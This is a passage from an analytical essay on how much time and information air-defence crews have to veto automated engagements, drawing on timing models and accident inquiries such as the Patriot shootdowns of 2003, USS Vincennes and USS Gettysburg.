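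That omission is large. Suppose a Standard Missile 2, travelling at the speed Jones and colleagues list for it, had to intercept the hypersonic missile 50 km from the ship. The hypersonic missile would reach that point 76 seconds after detection, and the interceptor would need 42 seconds to get there. The ship would have to launch within 34 seconds, but in the model the decisions before launch take about twice that long, even with full automation. The team also excluded two Army radars, with ranges of 10 and 20 km, because they left well under a minute to respond. The model therefore does not cover short-range rockets, which give people the least time to respond.

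Thakur (2026), in *Why Missile Defence Now Depends On Resilient Sensors And Command Networks*, argues that a missile defence is credible only while at least one trusted and authorised path stays open from detection to decision and engagement. His framework is conceptual and has no timings, but it implies that any time budget is vulnerable to delays in communication and authorisation. A crew with 60 seconds to spare can lose all of them waiting for an answer over a jammed link, or for permission from a headquarters that has stopped responding.

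### What each kind of takeover requires

When an operator has too little time to act, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will. This is so even though approving and vetoing can take the same time and the same finger movement. Whoever chose the mode has then effectively decided whether the weapon fires at each target that follows.

Patriot's operator override time, the preset delay before an automatic shot, takes up part of the time available to launch. Suppose an approaching aircraft leaves the system 25 seconds to launch. A 30-second delay would make the shot too late, while a 10-second delay would preserve the shot but leave no time for a radio call. Commanders have to choose the delay before they know which target will appear, so a setting that gives the crew enough time to stop a shot at a slow aircraft may let a faster threat through.

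Having time to intervene doesn't help a crew if the controls are too crude. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement. Commanders improvised one in 2003 by holding launchers in standby. This effectively restored the need for approval, but the approval covered a launcher and everything it might shoot at rather than a single doubtful track. It suits a quiet period, when someone can investigate before releasing the launchers. In a raid, bringing them back to ready also uses up some of the time the crew has to act.

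A crew that can abort its interceptor in flight has extra time, because it can keep checking after launch. Against the sea-skimming missile at 900 metres per second, the interceptor's 6-second flight would extend the crew's 9 seconds to 15, less the time needed to send the abort command. A long-range interceptor adds more time. A gun operator can cut a burst short but cannot recall shells already fired.

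Running an engagement by hand takes the most time and attention. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes how this works on Rapier, a British short-range missile. The operator searches for the target through an optical tracker, then uses a joystick to keep it centred while the missile flies along his line of sight. A person can do this quickly enough to hit an aircraft, but only for one target at a time. If each engagement took 20 seconds, engaging twenty drones would take 400 seconds, twice the time available in the earlier illustration.

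A crew can change the settings hours before a raid, for example by closing a zone to automatic fire or correcting a safe corridor, so the change takes no time from the engagement. But the crew then has to predict which targets will appear and how friendly aircraft will behave.

### Phalanx and the rocket-defence guns

Phalanx, the gun that protects American warships at close range, leaves more time for a veto than its reputation suggests. According to a sequence that Watts and Bode quote, its search radar acquires a missile at 10 miles, its fire-control radar locks on at 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile travelling at 1,100 km an hour would take about 42 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2, and one travelling at 900 metres per second would take about 14.

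A sailor could therefore stop the gun before it fired at a slower missile if he had a reason to, but he would rarely have time to find one by asking another ship. Watts and Bode report that crews use automatic mode when they seem to lack time to deliberate. Newer versions of the gun have control stations where operators can identify helicopters and fast boats by sight before firing. Crews using the same weapon can therefore identify some targets themselves, but have time only for a hurried veto over others.

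In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km an hour for missiles of this kind, so it would have been about 5 seconds away. American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, or at least 42 seconds away at the same speed. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the crew had used Phalanx instead of a longer-range weapon. The crew could have detected the missile late, decided slowly or missed with an earlier interceptor.

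Crews of land-based guns have less time. MANTIS, a German system that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, has a listed response time of 4 to 5 seconds and a range of 3 km. In the simplified model, a rocket fired from 10 km away covers its last 3 km in about 10 seconds. The gun's response takes roughly half of that, and the shells need part of the rest to reach the rocket. Radar may detect the rocket earlier, but even a few extra seconds would leave the crew little time for discussion.

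MANTIS's crew therefore makes its main decision earlier, when it assesses the air situation and chooses whether to activate the system. Once activated, the system engages targets by itself, but the crew can shut it down quickly if it aims at the wrong thing or the situation changes. A shutdown may come too late to save the first aircraft in danger but still save the next one.

Other short-range weapons are similarly fast. Watts and Bode list 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, 4 to 6 for Russia's Pantsir and 6 for France's Crotale missile. They took these figures from open sources, including manufacturers' publicity, and warn that such information can be vague or contradictory. The machines' speed suggests how little time a person might have, but it doesn't show what crews do in that time.

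### Who fires Iron Dome

Accounts of Iron Dome disagree about whether people make the decision to fire. *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (Raviv, 2018) says that short-range attacks from Gaza leave less than 15 seconds to decide. It says an automated system makes the choice while five soldiers, who have no time to press a fire button, monitor it from a trailer. An article in Israel Today says instead that soldiers always make the final decision and push the firing switch.

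Lieutenant O's account is closer to the second version. He said he decides for his group and approves the interceptor, sometimes within three to five seconds. When he had more time to respond to an enemy drone, he got a superior's permission before shooting it down.

Both accounts could be true, but of different modes, periods or targets. Raviv described the system's design, while O described his service during the war that began in October 2023. The accounts also differ less than they first appear to, because even if O presses the switch himself, he may rely on the computer for nearly everything he knows about the rocket. The computer has predicted where it will land, and nobody can recalculate its path in four seconds. O's approval could be useful if he knows something he didn't get from the computer, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.

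Crews have even less time per target when many rockets arrive at once. Another Iron Dome officer, Lieutenant N, told The Jerusalem Post about four hours of constant defence on 7 October 2023, during which Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets. That averages about one every 5 seconds, though not all of them fell within her battery's area. She said the four hours felt like 10 minutes, and that it was better to act on training and instinct than to analyse too much. That may be sensible when nearly every track is a rocket, but it is a poor way to identify a track that is something else.

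### Supervision in the moment and control beforehand

Some researchers conclude from these speeds that human control has become meaningless. Their case is strong for short-range rockets and fast sea-skimming missiles. Watts and Bode describe the Crotale operator as supervising the system only through a "time-restricted veto". If he has four seconds and no independent information, he can do little to make the shot safer.

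Crews do have time to intervene against long-range missiles, such as those from Iran and Yemen that Israel's Arrow system engages. Extrapolating the formula for rockets to a missile fired from 1,500 km away gives a flight time of about nine minutes. The commander of the Arrow battalion, who is naturally inclined to stress his soldiers' role, told Ohana in *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System* that the work depends on people more than outsiders realise. One person ultimately decides when to press the button. On the night of Iran's first attack, in April 2024, dozens of people, including senior commanders, filled the interception centre.

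Others argue that people should exercise control before the attack. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out three practical measures that have gained wide support in United Nations discussions. People can limit the weapon itself (for example, its types of target), limit where it operates, and supervise it during use. On this view, a crew that has closed the airliners' corridor to automatic fire has exercised control even if it has no time to veto a particular shot.

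The large raids partly support this. In June 2025 the Patriot crews at Al Udeid had about two minutes to defeat Iran's missiles, but they had begun preparing much earlier. General Caine, quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*, said they heard increasing talk of an attack during the day. Near sunset, headquarters ordered them to make sure the batteries pointed north. The soldiers outside then turned a key that gave control of the missiles to the lieutenant in the vehicle.

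By the time the missiles appeared, people had already decided where to look, who would be in charge and that an attack was likely. *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan* (2025) reports that Caine still described the crews as having "only seconds to make complex decisions". The two minutes could leave only seconds for each decision. Suppose they ran from detection to impact, tracking took 10 seconds, and interception had to happen 20 km away. At typical speeds, a crew would have about 80 seconds before it had to launch the first interceptor. If it had to judge ten missiles in turn, it would have about 8 seconds for each.

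Israel also had warning before the April 2024 raid, which included 120 ballistic missiles among more than 550 weapons. Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defence organisation, said in CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* (2024) that each shift had rehearsed different scenarios beforehand. Afterwards he showed American colleagues slides from an exercise held a few weeks earlier, and they laughed at how closely it resembled the real attack. Rehearsal may have let crews do much of their thinking before the raid, when they had more time. However, Patel was describing his own organisation's success, and he did not say how often an operator had overruled the computer.

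Crews cannot count on advance warning. Patel called the Houthi missile that Arrow 2 intercepted on 31 October 2023 a surprise, since Israel had not expected the Houthis to join the war. The system worked without extra preparation, which is reassuring, but the interception did not test whether its earlier settings would have protected a friendly aircraft.

Settings protect friendly aircraft best when those aircraft behave differently from the threat. No airliner climbs and falls like a rocket, so a rule based on flight path can separate the two with little human help. A jet returning low towards its carrier may look much more like an anti-ship missile, and Gettysburg's crew mistook one for a missile. A rule strict enough to protect every such jet might also let a missile through, so the crew needs a working identification system, a shared flight plan or some other independent evidence.

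Earlier decisions can also go out of date. Puscas notes that operators may need to intervene when events "invalidate planning assumptions". On the night Gettysburg fired, the Houthis responded faster than expected, so commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence. The change surprised the ship's captain, who called his superiors about it. The air defence plan had not received full approval or reached every unit, according to Marine Corps Times. The Navy had hours to correct the crew's understanding of where Navy jets would be, far more time than the crew had once a jet appeared on the screen as a missile.

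## Accident investigations

Calculations show how much time a crew could have had. After an accident, investigators can often use recordings, wreckage and witnesses to establish what the crew did with that time. Four questions help in comparing accidents: whether the crew noticed that something was wrong, whether they had the skill to work out what it was, whether they had enough time, and whether their displays showed the information they needed. Even an alert and expert crew cannot correct an error if they never receive the evidence of it.

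### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery challenged the object by radio and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and that the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. No one in either account doubted that the symbol was correct.

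The Patriot crew saw little on their display to make them doubt that the jet was an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's software defined these missiles broadly enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards the base fitted the definition. The British board thought the definition should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The radio challenge should have exposed the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder never sent the encrypted reply that would have prevented the launch. The transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The board listed this as a contributory factor, though loading the codes would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

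The crew also could not compare the track with a wider picture of the sky. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no data link of its own and reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a better picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The board called the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army had given them little chance to learn the skill they needed, so they probably lacked it from the start.

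In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army's lessons-learned centre said that Patriot tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge described a similar loss of skill, but the centre blamed the Army's training priorities, not automation.

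A minute was probably long enough for the crew to radio someone better informed, if they had had a good link. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so they had a strong reason not to wait.

British and American investigators stressed different causes. CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the U.S. Army used it. These findings are compatible, because a working transponder would have prevented the accident and narrower criteria for classifying a target as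 a missile might have prevented it too.

### The Navy F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes CENTCOM's summary of the case. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading towards it. The reports made the operators at all three posts "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches. CENTCOM did not explain how so many people had mistaken a plane for a missile.

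Hawley gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to radar interference. Since the Tornado accident, commanders had kept launchers on standby as a safeguard. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

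The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. They may describe the same order, since an investigator could record an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. Hawley led the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns and had access to the boards' reports, and his version explains how an interceptor meant for a ballistic missile reached a jet. But he published it almost 14 years after the event, and he had urged the Army to be cautious about automatic mode as early as 1992.

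Interference has some support as a cause. The Army acknowledges in its history of the campaign, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, that electronic signals interfered with one another and could have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, a missile defence critic at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together may have picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets.

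The operators apparently took the second battery's report as independent confirmation. If Postol is right, the report was much weaker evidence than that, because the same interference could have misled both batteries.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director's mistake was more about the weapon's settings than about what was in the air. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but it meant that an order to get ready could launch a missile.

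In a third incident that spring, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover. No one was at the console to notice a mistake, so the crew's vigilance and skill were not factors.

The Defense Science Board treated the shootdowns as failures of the whole air defence network. The encrypted identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and Patriot's links with airborne radar and Navy ships were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". The board also found that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

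### Two in eleven

The most quoted statistic about these accidents, from Hawley's (2007) *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, is that 18 percent of American Patriot units' engagements in the 2003 campaign were fratricides. Of the 11 engagements, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* mistakenly calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although the system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

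The figure of 18 percent is correct, but it answers only one question.

| Two shootdowns compared with | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | How often a Patriot engagement was against a friendly aircraft |
| 11 engagements and 6 missiles deliberately left alone | 12% | How often a known decision to fire or hold fire was a fratricide |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | How often a flight ended in a Patriot shootdown |
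| All friendly aircraft that the system mislabelled | Unknown | How often crews failed to stop an error |

The first rate is based on only 11 engagements, so luck has a large effect on it. If those engagements were a random sample of Patriot engagements under similar conditions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

The second rate uses a wartime statement by a CENTCOM spokeswoman. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports her saying that Patriot units had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. The Army's history later counted at least 23 Iraqi missiles, including cruise missiles, and gave no official reason why Patriot had not engaged nine of them. Crews may have been right to hold fire on some of those nine, and nobody may have noticed others in time.

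Many of the 41,000 flights probably never passed near a battery, so the third rate understates the danger to those that did. The Defense Science Board used the number to argue that even a very rare error was likely to happen to someone, because with so many flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts only 54 batteries, which hardly affects the argument.

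The last rate, the share of the software's errors that crews caught, would be the most informative about crews. If the software had labelled 40 friendly aircraft as missiles and crews had stopped 38 of the engagements, they would have caught 95 percent of its errors. If it had mislabelled only two aircraft and crews had stopped neither engagement, they would have caught none. In both cases, two of the eleven engagements would have been mistaken.

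### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had recordings from Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. They showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and one had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought this sailor had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft.

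The crew warned the airliner by radio several times and got no reply. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him, but the belief that it was an attacking fighter prevailed. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat.

Fogarty suggested that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had led people to distort the data unconsciously. If so, automation was not the main cause. Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly, and the captain chose to fire. A simple automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing might even have helped.

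The design of the displays still made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude on a small display, remember the number and compare it with the next reading. In the laboratory, tasks that rely on memory in this way have produced some of the clearest losses of sensitivity.

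Aegis also gave the airliner a new track number when it combined its own track with one from Sides, and the old number later went to another aircraft, which was descending. Some later analysts suspect that someone asked about the old number and received the altitude of the descending aircraft. If so, the data were correct, but the crew had good reason to misunderstand them.

The crew had several minutes to decide, far longer than the crew that fired on the Tornado, though the gunboats took up much of their attention. The extra time helped little because they interpreted each new report as confirmation of an attack.

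*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites Flight 655 as one case for its argument that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". That description fits the Patriot accidents better than Flight 655, because a large team aboard the Vincennes had a major role in identifying the aircraft and still misidentified it.

People also misidentify aircraft when no automated missile battery is involved. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later press reports, collected by Air Data News, said that a single Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down all three. On 4 December 2026 an American pilot ejected from his F-16 after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according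 to the preliminary assessment quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). Fighters are also heavily automated, and too little has been published to divide the blame between pilot and equipment.

### USS Gettysburg

When the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired on two Navy jets in December 2024, its crew lacked some of the data they needed. Two airmen ejected before a missile destroyed the first jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a 152-page investigation report a year later but blacked out many of its conclusions.

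The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. According to the passages quoted by TWZ, the ship's identification system sometimes displayed old information or failed to match a transponder's reply to the right track. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions was also degraded. Air Force Times reports that it failed completely for about three hours that evening and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

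As a result, the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". It is unclear from the published accounts whether the software or a sailor first identified the jets as anti-ship missiles. The captain made the decision to fire, which the "unknown" label did not require. The investigators said his decision was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, and neither responsible nor prudent.

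The sailors on watch aboard Gettysburg did not know that the identification system was failing, so the absence of a friendly reply looked like much better evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose a working system recognises 95 percent of friendly aircraft and a missile never replies. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults cut recognition to 30 percent, silence is only about 1.4 times as likely from a missile, and a crew that knows about the fault can discount the silence. Gettysburg's crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

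Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 p.m., the minute the shooting began, a legal officer with the carrier group saw that a track people had identified as an enemy missile was correctly marked as friendly. Calls to cease fire followed, but they went unheard or ignored.

Gettysburg's training with its carrier group was poor. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier, and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. An official in the group said he would have liked a joint exercise of more than two days, with time to try something else when a procedure did not work. The sailors may have been competent at their own consoles but short of practice with the aircraft and ships around them, a weakness that long reliance on automation does not explain.

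U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. On Vincennes, a brief suggestion had not been enough. The Truman investigators found that the cruiser's captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

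The Navy has since treated both equipment and training as causes of the accident. Officers told reporters that the identification problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. It has also introduced 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Better software should reduce the number of jets that appear as "unknown", but the crew will still need to know when it has stopped working.

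### Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, a day after the American war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit an Army command centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reported the Army inquiry's finding that the drone had evaded the defences. ABC also reviewed a heavily redacted copy of the inquiry's report, and its account appears in KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026). Neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone, and no alarm sounded, so there was nothing on the screen to misread.

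Alarms had been sending soldiers to the bunkers since 10 p.m. the night before. The third sounded at 7 a.m., and the all-clear came two and a half hours later. As soldiers walked back to work, they heard an unusual noise for about 10 seconds, and then a drone struck the roof.

Even an alert, well-trained watchkeeper could not have caught this drone on a display. Whoever gave the all-clear presumably relied on sensors that showed an empty sky, and there seems to have been little else to check except the noise. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in 10 seconds. Ten seconds might give a soldier time to drop to the ground, but hardly enough time to identify the drone and shoot it down.

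The decisions that mattered were made before the attack. Planners had moved troops to the port because intelligence suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack it. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties (Times Republican, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026). Some survivors disagree. One told CBS that he would put the post's fortification "in the none category" (Washington Examiner, *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces*, 2026). Others said that leaders had failed to act on warnings about the post's weak defences, but military officials dispute this (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

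In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Four months earlier, Army commanders had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. They had also refused a request for a radar better able to detect drones, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

### Four questions, five accidents

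| Accident | Did anyone doubt the identification? | Did the crew have the skill? | Did they have time? | Did their displays show what they needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Apparently not | Qualified, but with little training on false alarms | About a minute | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently not | The director may have misunderstood the effect of his order | Probably very little | No, they showed a missile |
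| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, one officer | Trained, but misread the aircraft's height and speed | Several minutes, during a gun battle | Yes, in an awkward form |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not effectively before the first shot | Little practice with the carrier group | Unclear before the first shot, up to a minute before the second | No, and the crew did not know it |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | There was nothing to identify | Not tested | About 10 seconds after the first sound | No |

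Only the Vincennes crew had the correct information in front of them. Watching the console more closely would probably not have prevented the other four accidents. Bainbridge's account of bored monitors who lose their skills therefore explains only part of what went wrong. In several of these cases, crews accepted false labels too easily, but they also lacked the outside information that would have given them reason to object.

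### What accident reports leave out

Investigators already know the outcome when they judge a crew's decisions. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias. The judgement on Gettysburg's captain may have the same bias. Investigators spent months assembling information from several ships and aircraft, and a fact described as "available" may have been on a screen somewhere without the captain having seen it.

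Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight. The Army had years before the war to teach crews about false alarms. Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify tracks, but that this information never reached operator training. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", a judgement people could have reached before either aircraft was lost.

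Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The Navy withheld the names of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown and any punishments they received. Before the Army released its findings on Port Shuaiba, The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reported that the Army would not share the technical details of how the drone got through. There is good reason to withhold such details, since an enemy could exploit them, but readers often need them to tell a crew's mistake from a software fault.

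The armed forces also investigate themselves, and may prefer explanations that damage them less, such as a broken transponder rather than a flawed training system. Several soldiers who were at Port Shuaiba have said they doubt the Army's internal review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The British inquiry into the Tornado was a useful check because a second country had lost its own airmen and could examine the American evidence.

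Even a complete and candid accident report covers only a failure, so it cannot show by itself whether inexperience makes accidents more likely. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was newly trained, but if half of all Patriot crews were newly trained, about half of the accidents would involve such crews even if experience made no difference. To measure the effect of experience, investigators would also need to know how new and experienced crews handled similar false tracks that did not end in a shootdown.

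Cases in which a crew noticed a false label and held fire mostly go unrecorded in public. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft. Some of those crews may have caught the error, or the aircraft may have flown out of range. An army could find out how often crews catch such errors by logging every track that a crew relabelled or refused to engage, along with what the object turned out to be.

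## Interviews with and observation of Patriot crews

The U.S. Army has sponsored two studies in which researchers watched Patriot crews train and asked them about their job. Such studies can cover more of a crew's working life than accident reports, which leave out most of it. The earlier study began in 2004 with Major General Vane's email about boredom and panic, in which he asked how to "establish vigilance at the proper time".

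### The Patriot Vigilance project

According to Hawley, Vane was already worried by operators' "lack of vigilance", their apparent "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and their "absolute trust in automation". Army boards had examined each of the 2003 shootdowns in detail. Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how air defence had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable.

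Hawley and his team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observing training and operations. They traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated functions without working out which tasks would remain for the operators, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes in classifying tracks, but nobody had tested this. Successive upgrades had gradually turned the operators into supervisors, while training, tactics and staffing had changed little.

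Crews trusted the software partly because the Army had taught them to. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, users still believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Units taught air battles much as they taught soldiers to pack up and set up the equipment, as a routine to master, and evaluators graded crews on that routine. A crew could pass, and sincerely believe it was ready for combat, with little practice at judging whether the computer had identified a track correctly.

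The Army also tended to put inexperienced people at the key consoles in both batteries and battalions. This weakened an important safeguard, because a battery that is unsure about a track asks its battalion for help.

Hawley warned against blaming the crews, who had largely done what the Army trained them to do. His team recommended developing more expert crews and redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers, not the software, would make the final decision to fire.

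### Hawley's history of automatic mode

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse.

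Hawley writes that the Army kept automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. In 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Afterward, he says, the Army was pleased with itself, grew complacent and began to rely on automatic mode. It also reduced its crews' experience level and training. By Bainbridge's argument, relying more on automation called for more experienced and better-trained crews.

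In 1992, while working on another automation project at Fort Bliss, Hawley urged system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode. His advice had no effect, and he wrote an unpublished paper on what research into people and automation implied for air defence. Twelve years later he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 campaign.

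### A witness with a stake in the story

Hawley was unusually well placed to write this history. He had been an air defence officer in the early 1970s, worked on Patriot studies before the system was fielded, and saw the classified reports on the shootdowns. But he was also judging whether the Army should have listened to him. When his director asked about Vane's email, Hawley replied that the shootdowns had not surprised him. He therefore had an explanation before he began to investigate, and may have given more weight to evidence that fitted it.

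His description of the 2004 study omits the number of interviews, and the team did not compare Patriot crews with crews of a less automated weapon. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of automation from those of short training and inexperience. Crews this poorly prepared might also have made serious mistakes with an older weapon.

Hawley himself reported the warrant officer's compliment, and the 1992 paper was not public before the war. His 1994 report for the Army Research Institute is better evidence of foresight, since it made much of the same argument in print nine years before the shootdowns. But it is easier to warn that operators may trust a machine too much than to predict when and how they will shoot down an aircraft.

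The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reached similar conclusions in its report for fiscal year 2007. It found that PDB-6, a software upgrade the Army had developed to correct problems from the 2003 campaign, increased some operators' workload. Some tasks also required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. These findings are only partly independent of Hawley's, because he was the human-factors evaluator in that test.

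The later reports are more persuasive because they repeat the finding. In fiscal year 2014, DOT&E wrote that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, that no money was available to fix this, and that managers had accepted the resulting risk to the next operational test. Three years later, DOT&E reached the same conclusion about training for another upgrade and noted the same problem in three earlier tests. The following year, it called the training shortfalls "long-standing" and identified new problems in fitting the system to its users. These public summaries do not describe the operators' mistakes. They support Hawley's criticism of the training, but not specifically his view that crews trusted the machine too much.

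The tests may also have been easier than real duty. In its 2017 report, DOT&E asked the Army to use test units with a realistic mix of skill and to launch targets without warning during a longer period. A crew that knows roughly when a target will appear does not face the problem Vane asked about.

### Reforms after 2003

Hawley thinks the Army's most important reform was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to query the system about a track's label.

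After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley objected that a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived during that campaign, so it never became clear what harm the rule might have done.

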